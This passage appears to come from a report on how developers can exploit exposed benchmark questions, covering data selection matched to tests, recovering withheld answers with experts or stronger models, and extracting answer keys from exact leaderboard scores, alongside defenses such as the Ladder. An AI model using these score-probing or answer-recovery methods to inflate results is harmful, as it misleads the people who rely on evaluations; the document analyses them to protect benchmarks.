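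Hübotter and colleagues also tried to work out how much of the gain must come from better reasoning and not from learning the answer format. Let *A*₀ and *A*_T be the accuracy before and after training, and let *W*₀ be the share of the untrained model's responses that had a readable answer. They assume that the reasoning in unreadable responses is correct no more often than in readable ones. The untrained model's reasoning was then correct at most *A*₀/*W*₀ of the time, which gives

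improvement in reasoning ≥ *A*_T − *A*₀/*W*₀

For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, *A*₀/*W*₀ is 29.9%. If the assumption holds, at least 21.0 of the 29.2 points came from better reasoning, as did at least 6.0 of the 15.6 points on MATH-500.

For Qwen3-4B-Instruct on AIME 2024, the score rose by 7.5 points, but the minimum gain from better reasoning is −26.3. About 39% of the untrained model's responses evidently had no readable answer, so its reasoning might have been correct up to 86% of the time. This method therefore can't show whether the reasoning improved or got worse. Answer format matters less when comparing selected tasks with random ones, since training on either gives the model practice in writing readable answers.

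Training on selected tasks probably helped Qwen3-8B solve questions it couldn't solve before, as well as making its existing answers more consistent. The share of AIME 2025 questions it solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 56.7% to 78.5%, but on Codeforces the share rose only from 42.6% to 43.7%.

### Curricula chosen for other questions

Hübotter and colleagues tested each trained version of Qwen3-8B on all seven benchmarks. On every benchmark, the best score came from the curriculum chosen for it. A curriculum chosen for one mathematics benchmark also worked fairly well on the other mathematics benchmarks, but curricula chosen for unrelated benchmarks did much worse. Programming curricula helped more with mathematics than mathematics curricula helped with programming.

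The comparison between AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 comes closest to a matched control. On each year's test, that year's curriculum did better than the other year's, which would suggest some gain specific to the test. But Hübotter and colleagues rescaled the scores on each benchmark, which hides the size of the difference in points, and a few correct answers could reverse the order.

Choosing a separate curriculum for each of the 30 AIME 2025 questions gave a higher score than choosing one for the whole test, so the method does not depend on having many test questions together. Doing the same for every user's question would take a lot of compute, since a curriculum of 1,000 tasks requires 32,000 practice responses.

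A developer who knows the type of test can make suitable training data without any of its questions. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Question Begets Question*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for the AIME tests of 2025 and 2026 using only problems from 1983 to 2024 and new variants of them. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, wrote the variants and their answers, for example by asking for a triangle's inradius instead of its area. In each of 20 rounds, it wrote variants of problems that the Qwen model solved in 8 to 15 of 16 attempts.

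This raised pass@1 on the two tests from 5.6% to 16.5%. Training on the 1,005 old problems alone gave 11.5%, and training on the same number of variants without the round-by-round selection gave 14.5%. None of this gain came from tailoring the training data to the tests. Bao and colleagues did not try choosing variants that resemble the 2025 and 2026 questions, so it is unknown how much more that would have added.

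### Pretraining data matched to benchmarks

A developer can use benchmark questions in the same way to choose the text for a model's initial training. Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, targeted ten standard benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and PIQA. They normally used examples from the benchmarks' training sets, which contain the same kind of questions as the test but not the test questions themselves. Lambada, a word-prediction benchmark, has only a test set, so they used a third of it for selection and the rest for scoring.

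Their method has four steps:

1. A program represents the benchmark examples and a sample of 10 million web documents as vectors.
2. Each benchmark example ranks the documents by similarity, and a document's score is the best rank it gets from any example.
3. A fast classifier learns to recognize the top 10% of the sample.
4. The classifier scores the whole pool, and the model trains on the best-scoring 10% of the text.

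The selected documents are rarely copies. Even the top-ranked ones typically had a similarity of only about 0.5 to the nearest example, where 1 means identical.

Mizrahi and colleagues also selected documents once with the training examples and once with the test examples, a comparison that is missing for test-time curricula. The next table gives average scores on the ten benchmarks, in percent, for models with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens.

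| Examples used to select the training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None, no selection | 56.0 |
| Reddit explanations and chatbot training data | 60.2 |
| 39 other benchmarks | 60.9 |
| Training sets of the ten benchmarks | 62.3 |
| Test sets of the ten benchmarks | 62.4 |

Selecting training data with the test sets raised scores by 6.4 points, but only 0.1 points of that gain was specific to the test questions, which could easily be chance. Selecting with 39 other benchmarks gave 4.9 points, so much of the gain did not require the benchmarks being tested. When Mizrahi and colleagues removed passages from the pool that overlapped with the test, the average fell by only 0.2 points. The experiment is good evidence that exact test questions add almost nothing when a developer has plenty of similar ones and uses them only to select general text. It is weaker evidence about a curriculum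 of 1,000 solved problems, where each problem has much more influence.

Choosing training data that resembles a benchmark's questions can still make the benchmark a worse measure of general ability. In longer training runs of 1.4 trillion tokens, models trained on data chosen to resemble the ten benchmarks scored 66.5% on them, compared with 64.8% for models trained on data from a standard quality filter. On the 39 other benchmarks, the targeted models scored 44.2%, compared with 46.3% for the filter.

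Choosing training text to resemble a single benchmark has stronger effects. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, a model trained on text resembling those questions scored 48.8%, while a model trained on text resembling PIQA scored 17.3%. The PIQA model also scored 27.0% on MMLU, close to guessing, compared with 53.0% for a model trained on text resembling MMLU.

Mizrahi and colleagues trained more than 500 models of different sizes and found that the best share of the data pool to keep rises with the amount of computation used in training, from about 3% at 10²⁰ operations to about 30% at 10²³. Keeping only a very small share may therefore work less well for the largest models.

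### More data from Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter any prompt, see responses from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. A developer that serves its own model to the site receives every prompt people send to that model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined how much such data could help.

They fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter base model from the company Cohere, each for the same number of training steps. Chatbot Arena supplied 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples, and the rest came from a general collection. They compared each version's responses with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The last column of the table gives results on a different kind of test, as a check.

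| Share of Arena data | Wins on ArenaHard (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate on ArenaHard rose by 26.4 points, while accuracy on MMLU fell slightly. Singh and colleagues describe ArenaHard as a held-out set, so the gain came from training on similar prompts, not the test prompts themselves. Some test prompts may still have been in the training data, because Arena users repeat prompts. Of the prompts the researchers collected from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or about 9% counting near-duplicates.

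Some of the gain may not have come from the prompts. Fine-tuning also needs a response to each prompt, and the two collections probably differed in the style and quality of their responses, which would affect a judge's preferences. There was also only one model for each mixture. The experiment still shows that a developer can get a large advantage from a steady supply of similar prompts. Singh and colleagues note that a developer can use those prompts without training on them directly, either to decide how much of each data source to include or to produce similar examples.

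### Translation contests

In machine-translation contests, the organizers publish the sentences to translate but withhold the reference translations. Entrants can therefore use the test sentences to choose training data from large collections of translated sentences.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *SJTU-NICT's Supervised and Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Systems*, describe an entry that won several categories of a 2020 news-translation contest. For each translation direction, they searched the training data for sentences that shared rare words with the test and fine-tuned their combined models on the closest matches. The BLEU score rose from 34.0 to 34.2 for Polish to English and from 48.6 to 48.8 for English to Chinese. They did not compare this with fine-tuning on sentences chosen another way, so even these 0.2-point gains may not be due to the test sentences.

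Poncelas, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and Way (2019), in *Transductive Data-Selection Algorithms for Fine-Tuning Neural Machine Translation*, ran a more careful comparison. They trained a German-to-English model for 12 passes through 4.5 million sentence pairs. For the 13th pass, they used either all the pairs again or 100,000 to 500,000 pairs chosen to match the test's exact source sentences. One of their selection rules halves the value of a phrase each time a selected sentence includes it, which favors variety for much the same reason that SIFT does.

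On news, the full 13th pass gave a BLEU score of 26.34 and the best selection gave 26.55. On health texts, the scores were 33.14 and 34.14. Selection probably helped more on health because most of the training data was closer to news and only a few sentences were relevant to health.

Both are total gains, and the health result suggests that much of the gain could come from knowing the domain. A 13th pass on a separate collection of medical translations, chosen without looking at the test sentences, gave a score of 34.69. But that collection contained new material, while the selected sentences came from data the model had already been trained on 12 times.

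Using the test sentences to select training data did not make up for an unsuitable pool. Poncelas and colleagues ran a 13th pass on another collection, which they had expected to suit news, and the score fell to 24.05. When they used the test sentences to select 100,000 pairs from that collection, the score rose to at most 25.46, still below the 26.34 from the original data.

Two other entries used the model's own translations. Poncelas, Way and Sarasola (2018), in *The ADAPT System Description for the IWSLT 2018 Basque to English Translation*, made a rough English translation of the test, selected 50,000 similar English sentences, and had a model translate those into Basque for new training pairs. BLEU rose from 14.26 to 14.50 on a development set of similar talks. If they selected the sentences only to match the test, as their description implies, that rise is an adaptation gain and does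 not measure any test-specific gain.

*The USYD-JD Speech Translation System for IWSLT 2021* (2021) describes a method closer to self-training. The team used its best model to translate the source sentences of the official validation and test sets, then fine-tuned on those translations. Scores rose on the official validation set, whose source sentences were part of this training, but fell on sentences the team had set aside from its ordinary training data.

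## Recovering the withheld answers

A developer who has the questions can also try to work out the answers and train on the pairs. This could raise scores much more than training on the questions alone. In the translation experiments, source sentences raised scores substantially only when they came with their translations. Withholding the answers protects a test only while recovering them takes more effort than a higher score is worth to the developer, so an evaluator needs a rough estimate of that effort.

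### Hiring experts

The most direct way to recover the withheld answers is to pay people to solve the questions. Epoch AI, the research organization that runs the FrontierMath benchmark, says in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field multiple hours, and the hardest take multiple days.

If a developer hires mathematicians at an assumed $150 an hour to answer 50 such questions, the cost depends mainly on how many of the questions take days.

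| Time needed | Expert hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours for every question | 150 | $22,500 |
| 6 hours for 40 questions, three 8-hour days for the other 10 | 480 | $72,000 |
| Five 8-hour days for every question | 2,000 | $300,000 |

In the middle case, recovering the answer to a typical question costs $900, and a hard one costs $3,600. Each question is worth 2 points on a 50-question test, so a model that memorizes the answers gains a point for every $450 spent on typical questions or $1,800 spent on hard ones. The developer can start with the cheaper questions and skip any that its model already solves.

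A developer without the answer key can look for experts' mistakes by comparing their answers. Suppose each expert is right 80% of the time and no two experts give the same wrong answer. If two experts solve every question and a third settles the 36% on which they disagree, about 90% of the final answers will be correct. The cost rises from $72,000 for one expert per question to about $170,000.

Hiring people who are merely good at mathematics may not be enough to recover the answers. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT where about forty strong undergraduates and subject experts, in eight teams, had 4.5 hours and internet access to solve 23 questions. Epoch AI's adjusted estimate of the human baseline was about 30% for one team, or 52% counting every question that at least one team solved. The teams spent about 180 person-hours, or nearly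 eight per question. A developer that bought the same effort would get usable answers to fewer than 52% of the questions, because it wouldn't know which team was right.

The answer key can also be wrong, in which case a developer who had paid for a correct solution would lose the point. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. That June, Epoch AI released a version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set.

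### Using a stronger or slower model

A strong model can label the questions for a weaker one, much as GPT-5-mini supplied the answers to Bao and colleagues' practice problems. The same model can also label the questions itself if given more time, either for one long attempt or a majority vote over many short ones. The developer then trains a faster version to give those answers immediately.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each of the 372 results on open mathematical problems that OpenAI released in October 2026 took 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000, which implies roughly $50 to $100 per million tokens. Epoch AI cuts off a model's attempt at a FrontierMath problem after a million tokens, so one full-length attempt at each of 50 questions would cost roughly $2,500 to $5,000, compared with the $72,000 for experts.

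Repeated attempts quickly remove that advantage. Making 16 full-length attempts per question would cost $40,000 to $80,000. But Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter over the past three years, or by a factor of about 13 per year. If that continues, the same 16 attempts will cost about $3,000 to $6,000 a year later. Nobody expects mathematicians' fees to fall that fast.

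### Label quality as models improve

Easily obtained labels are useful only if enough of them are right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives FrontierMath scores of 2%, then 24% after OpenAI's o3 model arrived, and 40.7% at the end of 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the score at 94% by September 2026. Some of the last rise may come from Epoch AI's corrections to the benchmark, since errors in the answer key would have lowered even a perfect solver's score.

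The next table compares a labeler that solves 25 of 100 questions with one that solves 94. The last two rows apply if the developer runs each labeler twice and keeps only the answers it repeats, assuming that each labeler repeats 80% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones.

| | 25% labeler | 94% labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 25 | 94 |
| Wrong labels | 75 | 6 |
| Score of a model that learns every label | 25% | 94% |
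| Correct labels among those repeated | 20 | 75 |
| Wrong labels among those repeated | 15 | 1 |

A model that could already solve 40% of the questions would lose 15 points by learning the weak labeler's answers and gain 54 by learning the strong labeler's. Filtering raises the share of the weak labeler's answers that are correct from 25% to 57%, but leaves only 20 correct answers. The strong labeler's repeated answers are 98% correct.

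The harm from wrong labels depends on the training method. Training a model directly on the labels teaches it the wrong answers along with the right ones. In reinforcement learning, a wrong label has no effect if the model never produces that answer, because every response then gets a reward of 0. A developer with the 25% labeler would probably do better with reinforcement learning, although the model could then learn only answers that it already produces some of the time.

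These figures show what a developer could do with exposed questions. They are not evidence that any developer did it, including OpenAI, which has access to part of FrontierMath.

The change between the two columns took less than two years, and the developer needed no further access to the test to benefit from it. If an evaluator had given out 50 FrontierMath questions when the best model solved 24%, anyone using that model as a labeler could have recovered about 12 answers. By September 2026, the same questions would have yielded about 47. The evaluator can't take the questions back, so the protection has to last as long as people use the scores.

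By then, the leading model has little to gain from cheating on that test. The risk is greater for comparisons among smaller or cheaper models, whose developers can use a leading model to label the questions. If one of these models only memorized the final answers, almost none of its gain would carry over to new questions. Training on full worked solutions might teach it something more general, but the developer could get the same benefit by having the leading model solve similar questions that aren't on the test.

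A labeler's accuracy on one test is also a poor guide to its accuracy on another. In June 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best model got six or seven of ten research-level problems right. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tested five AI systems on 68 problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them open in August 2026. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). On a test like that, a model's answers would have been almost useless as labels unless the developer could tell which were correct.

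### Answers that are easy to check

For some questions, the developer does have a way to tell. Suppose a question asks for positive whole numbers that satisfy

*x*² − 61*y*² = 1

The smallest solution is *x* = 1,766,319,049 and *y* = 226,153,980. Finding it by trying *y* = 1, 2, 3 and so on would take about 226 million steps, but anyone can confirm it by substituting the numbers into the equation. If the question asks for the smallest solution, the developer also needs an argument that no smaller one exists.

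A check like this lets the developer use a model that is usually wrong. If a model finds the answer with probability *s* in each attempt, the probability of at least one correct answer in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

With *s* = 2% and *n* = 100, the chance that at least one attempt is correct is 87%. The check identifies the correct answer even if a wrong one is far more common, which a majority vote can't do. But a model that scores 2% on a benchmark won't necessarily have a 2% chance on each question. It may always solve one question in 50 and never solve the rest, in which case more attempts would add nothing.

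At *s* = 2%, the search takes 50 attempts on average to reach its first success. If each attempt uses a million tokens at the prices above, each answer costs $2,500 to $5,000, about as much as three days of an expert's time. At *s* = 20%, the search takes five attempts on average and costs $250 to $500.

A developer can often check programs in the same way, even if the evaluator keeps the official tests private. The developer can write a slow, simple program that tries every possibility and compare its output with that of a fast program on thousands of small inputs. This catches most wrong answers, but a program can be right on small inputs and too slow or wrong on large ones.

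He and colleagues' long training runs with majority votes ended in collapse. They also tried a method that relies on answers being easier to verify than to produce, and the model kept improving without collapsing. They call this evidence preliminary, but it suggests that a developer who can reliably check answers could train on a large set of exposed questions for much longer.

Answers to many FrontierMath questions are hard to check. The answer is often a single integer, and if it counts the members of a complicated family, nothing in the question confirms that the count is right. Solutions to two newer benchmarks from Epoch AI are easy to check. *FrontierMath Erdős* requires a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies every step of a formal proof. The benchmark described in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) consists of unsolved problems for which a program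 can test a proposed solution.

A developer can recover the answer to an unsolved problem only by solving it, because the evaluator has no answer to withhold. A first solution is a real achievement however much computing it took, but later scores can be misleading. A developer could privately spend far more than the limit of $300 per problem, use Lean to check which proofs are correct, and train a model to reproduce them within the limit. The model would then appear to solve hard problems cheaply. Published solutions create the same risk without any effort by the developer, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page already lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by someone.

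### What exact scores reveal

A developer can also learn answers from the evaluator's scores. Suppose a test has 50 yes-or-no questions and the evaluator reports an exact score for every answer file. The developer submits a file, changes the answer to the first question, and submits it again. If the score rises by 2 points, the new answer is right, and if it falls by 2 points, the old one was. By repeating this for each question, the developer gets the entire key, including any mistakes in it, after 51 submissions. At SuperGLUE's limit of six submissions a month, this would take about nine months.

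A developer with a better method would need fewer files. A score on 50 questions has 51 possible values, so it can carry up to log₂ 51 ≈ 5.7 bits of information. The answer key to 50 yes-or-no questions contains 50 bits, so no method can guarantee recovering it from fewer than nine scores.

When answers are large numbers, a developer can't work them out from scores alone, but scores are still valuable for checking good guesses. Suppose a strong model has labeled 50 questions and got 47 right. The developer submits the labels and learns from the score that three are wrong. It then leaves half of the answers blank, sees from the new score how many of the wrong ones are in that half, and repeats this with smaller groups. Finding each wrong answer takes at most six more submissions, so 19 submissions in total are enough to find all three. If each of those questions takes an expert three days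 to solve, experts can solve them for $10,800. Including the cost of the model's labels, the total is less than $16,000, compared with $72,000 for having experts solve all 50 questions.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that works even with random guesses. The developer submits *k* files of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. On average, the kept files agree with the key slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. On a test of *n* questions, the final file beats 50% by an amount proportional to √(*k*/*n*). For 500 files and 4,000 questions, a rough calculation gives a score of about 58%. The attack tolerates errors in the reported scores of up to 1/√*n*, or 1.6 points here, so rounding the scores to the nearest percent would not stop it.

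Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the public score. Under Kaggle's scoring system, the attack strongly inflated the public score, although the attacker didn't know which labels counted. The final file did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels.

Ordinary contestants may learn much less about the withheld answers. Blum and Hardt also examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle contest on predicting the quality of photographs. They found little overfitting, and most gaps between public and private scores were within the range expected by chance.

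### Revealing less with each score

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to report a new score only when it is a clear improvement. Their *Ladder* compares each new file's score with the participant's best reported score. If the new score is higher by more than a set margin, the Ladder rounds it to a multiple of the margin and reports it. Otherwise, it repeats the best reported score.

The Ladder would defeat the search for three wrong labels. Leaving answers blank only lowers the score, so the Ladder would keep returning the first result and the developer would learn nothing. With a margin of 5 points, correcting a single answer would not change the reported score either.

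The Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of questions. Under Kaggle's system, the worst-case error grows like √*k*, so increasing submissions from 100 to 10,000 makes the error ten times as large. With 4,000 questions, the same increase raises the Ladder's bound by only about 11%. In the simulated attack, the Ladder's error was no larger than one would expect from picking the best of *k* random files. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to the photograph contest, the rankings hardly changed.

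The drawback is that honest developers may not see real improvements on small tests. In a version that sets its own margin, the new file has to beat the old one by more than one standard error of the difference for the score to change. If two models differ on 10% of the questions, the margin is about 0.5 points on a test of 4,000 questions but 4.5 points on a test of 50. A developer whose model had really improved by 4 points on the small test would see no change.

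Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, study the more general problem of reusing a *holdout set*, data kept aside for testing. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's average result on the training data with its result on the holdout set. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close, which is a single bit of information. If they differ, the analyst gets a value with random noise added. The number of questions an analyst can safely ask grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than the square of that size.

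The same paper gives a second argument for why short replies are safer. If the replies so far total *b* bits, there are at most 2ᵇ possible sequences of replies. Suppose that for any one sequence, the next analysis has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a misleading result. Ten yes-or-no replies allow 1,024 sequences, so the overall chance is at most 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%. Ten exact scores on a 1,000-question test allow about 10³⁰ sequences, so the argument no longer puts a useful limit on that chance. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) later proposed a method that gives only yes-or-no replies.

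Thresholdout is meant for a holdout set that the analyst can reach only through the algorithm. The Ladder fits exposed questions better because it is designed for participants who have the questions and submit a list of answers. Its main weakness is that it keeps a separate record for each participant. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test questions needed to keep the error below a given level grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, so someone with ten accounts would require a test about ten times as large. The Ladder also doesn't protect against answers recovered by experts or a stronger model. A developer who trained on those answers would submit one file, and the Ladder would report its high score as a clear improvement.

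## Benchmarks that share their questions and withhold their answers

How much of this a developer can do depends on when it gets the questions and whose computers run the model. The table shows what each common arrangement makes possible, whether or not the rules allow it. "Train" covers training on the question text, training on majority votes, and choosing training data similar to the questions.

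| Arrangement | Train on the questions before the test | Work out the answers before the test | Update the model during the test | Learn answers from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public questions, participants upload answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but submission limits slow it down |
| One developer has the questions, evaluator runs the test | Yes | Yes | Only if the product does this for its users | Hardly |
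| Hidden questions, evaluator runs participants' code | No | No | Yes, within a time limit | Yes, slowly |
| Questions come out shortly before a deadline | Yes, for days or weeks | Only if that is enough time | Yes | No |
| Private questions go to the developer's servers during testing | Only for later models, if the developer keeps the questions | Only for later models, if the developer keeps the questions | Only if the product does this for its users | Hardly |

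### Public questions and a scoring server

GLUE and SuperGLUE publish their test questions and score uploaded answers on a server. Only the rules stop a participant from training on the questions, and the organizers can't easily tell from the uploaded answers whether someone did.

Some of SuperGLUE's withheld answers were available elsewhere. The WiC task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its labels come from WordNet and similar dictionaries, which sort example sentences by meaning, so a participant could look up many of the answers. *SuperGLUE* prohibits this. It also prohibits using other public versions of its data sets, because some divide the examples differently, and their training sets could therefore contain SuperGLUE's test questions with answers.

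A person could answer many of the other questions by hand. Estimated human accuracy is 100% on two of the tasks, COPA (which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event) and WSC (which asks what a pronoun refers to). COPA has 500 test questions and WSC has 146, so one person could write both answer keys in about 11 hours, assuming one minute per question.

GLUE's version of the pronoun task had a different weakness. Its training and development sets often contained the same sentence with different conclusions and opposite labels. For example, if a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase "because it is too big", then "the trophy is too big" is true and "the suitcase is too big" is false. A system that memorized the training labels could score far below chance, while a person who noticed the pattern could reverse the labels and score very well. SuperGLUE prevented this by not letting any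 sentence appear in both sets.

*RAFT* (2021), a text classification benchmark, also scores uploaded labels, but it has the opposite rule and encourages participants to train on its test texts. Each task has 50 labeled examples, no validation set, and a larger unlabeled test set. Its designers chose this rule because people who need to classify texts usually already have the unlabeled ones. In their experience with users of Elicit, a classification tool, people will label about 50 examples for a task with a few thousand unlabeled ones. RAFT therefore imitates a team sorting a fixed archive, and a transductive score is a fair forecast of how well a model would do on that archive.

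Dubey's experiments on 25 classification tasks started from RAFT's rule. They detected no gain specific to the test texts, which suggests that a RAFT score should also be a fair prediction of performance on new texts from the same source.

*Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) describes the first system to beat RAFT's human baseline, by 75.8% to 73.5%. RAFT's test labels are private, but anyone can read the test texts and label them by hand, so the paper goes too far when it argues that cheating by looking at the test is impossible. Still, hand labels only as accurate as the human baseline would have been of little use to a system that already scored 75.8%.

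Private answers offer less protection when the questions are easy for people. In *GAIA*, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) released 466 questions for AI agents, which may require web browsing or other tools, and withheld the answers to 300 of them for a leaderboard. People answered 92% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. If each question takes 15 minutes, one person could answer all 300 in 75 hours and get about 276 right. Those labels would have been far more accurate than any the best models of the time could produce.

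Evaluators also don't always use the protected questions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 23 evaluations on GAIA, all on the 165 questions in the public validation set. The best score was 64.8%. The answers to those questions are public too, so withholding the other 300 answers did not protect these scores.

### Hidden questions and submitted code

In some Kaggle contests, participants submit a program instead of a file of answers. Kaggle runs it on hidden inputs, usually without internet access and with a time limit. Participants can't train on the hidden questions beforehand, choose training data to match them, or pay someone to solve them. They have to rely on the public examples, but they can still get most of the adaptation gain if those examples resemble the hidden ones.

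The program can still adapt while it is running. It can refine its answers by majority vote, use the proportions and groupings in the test, or update its parameters, as the leading entries in ARC Prize's competition do. An organizer can prevent adaptation to the test as a whole by giving the program one question at a time and erasing everything it has stored before the next, though the program could still update on each question separately.

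Scores can also reveal facts about hidden inputs. For example, a participant can find out whether the hidden test has more than 1,000 questions by submitting a program that counts them and deliberately answers them all wrong if there are more. A score near zero then means the test has more than 1,000 questions. A program could report several facts at once by varying the number of deliberate errors, but each submission reveals only a few bits, so recovering a long question would take a very large number of submissions.

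This design is difficult to use with leading commercial models. The developer would have to give the evaluator the model's parameters, which are among the company's most valuable secrets. Most evaluators send their questions to the developer's service instead.

### Protein sequences before structures

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a contest held about every two years since 1994, gives entrants the amino acid sequences of proteins whose three-dimensional shapes haven't been published. The sequences come from laboratories that have determined the shapes or are about to. Entrants submit predicted shapes, and assessors compare these with the experimental results.

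Entrants can use the questions in almost any way, such as searching databases for related proteins, adapting a model to each sequence, and inspecting the predictions by hand. They are unlikely to recover the answers, because determining a structure in a laboratory usually takes longer than the contest allows. Repeated submissions don't help either, since the scores come out after the deadline.

Using the sequences is also fair, because a biologist who wants to predict a protein's shape already has its sequence. But if experts spend weeks on each protein, the result is a poor guide to how well the program works for someone who just runs it, so the contest gives automatic servers a separate deadline of a few days. The structures become public after the contest, so the test is no longer protected against future models that have trained on them.

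### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath's arrangement is unusual because one of the developers taking the test paid for it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It had access to the statements and solutions, except for a planned set of 50, for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Other developers therefore can't prepare in the same way.

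Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI, because the contract required the company's permission to name it. Epoch AI had asked before the announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model on December 20. That day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that o3 scored 25.2%, while no earlier model had solved more than 2% of the problems.

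Epoch AI did not explain who owned the problems and who could see them until January 2025. Many of the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems had not known this, although the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open with them.

OpenAI had also verbally agreed with Epoch AI not to train its models on the material. Under a ban on training, a developer could still test many versions of a model on the problems and keep the best one, or commission similar problems. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* asked whether OpenAI might have used the problems to check a process reward model, a program that grades the individual steps of a solution and can guide another model's training. In Meyer (2025), a critic named Marcus raised a similar question about data augmentation,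 which makes new training examples from existing material.

OpenAI's stated position went further than the agreement. According to meemi, whose post had brought the arrangement to wide attention, Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote that the company "did not use FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3". That would rule out both training on the problems and using them to choose between versions of a model. meemi accepted that this contradicted an earlier rumor about validation, and thought OpenAI had little time to use the problems before o3 anyway. But the statement covers only those two models, and outsiders cannot check it. meemi still expected OpenAI to use the problems in developing later models.

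Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. Epoch AI published its result in April 2025, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* describes it as lower than OpenAI's figure of about 25%.

That difference is weak evidence of contamination, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three other explanations. OpenAI may have used more computing power or better supporting software, and it tested the model on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

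### Two sets of withheld problems

In early discussion, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI referred to a holdout set that was "unseen-by-OpenAI". Glazer said at the time that Epoch AI was still developing the set, and according to the later clarification, OpenAI would receive the problem statements but not the solutions. In this report's terms, these were exposed questions with withheld answers. Many people had wrongly taken Besiroglu's phrase to mean that Epoch AI already had a finished set of problems that OpenAI had never received.

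A later set is closer to the original description. FrontierMath has three tiers ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and OpenAI commissioned a harder fourth tier of research-level problems. Epoch AI holds back both the statements and the solutions for 20 of the Tier 4 problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes the access terms in the most detail. Its figures are for the private problems in the benchmark's first version.

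| Problems | What OpenAI has | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | Statements and solutions | 237 |
| Tiers 1–3 | Statements only | 53 |
| Tier 4 | Statements and solutions | 28 |
| Tier 4 | Neither | 20 |

OpenAI has the statements but not the solutions for 53 problems. Withholding the solutions doesn't prevent OpenAI from using any method that needs only questions, though the agreement against training prohibits some of these methods. By late 2026, the leading models could also work out most of the missing answers.

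OpenAI can't use any of these methods on the 20 fully withheld problems unless it gets the questions in some other way. It could still train on similar problems, including the 28 in the same tier for which it has both questions and solutions. That would produce an adaptation gain without exposure to the 20.

### Scores on shared and withheld problems

Epoch AI has published separate scores for problems whose solutions OpenAI has and for problems in the two withheld sets. The GPT-5 Pro row counts problems that the model solved in at least one of two runs. The GPT-5.2 Pro figures come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

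| Model | Tier | OpenAI has the solutions | Withheld set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

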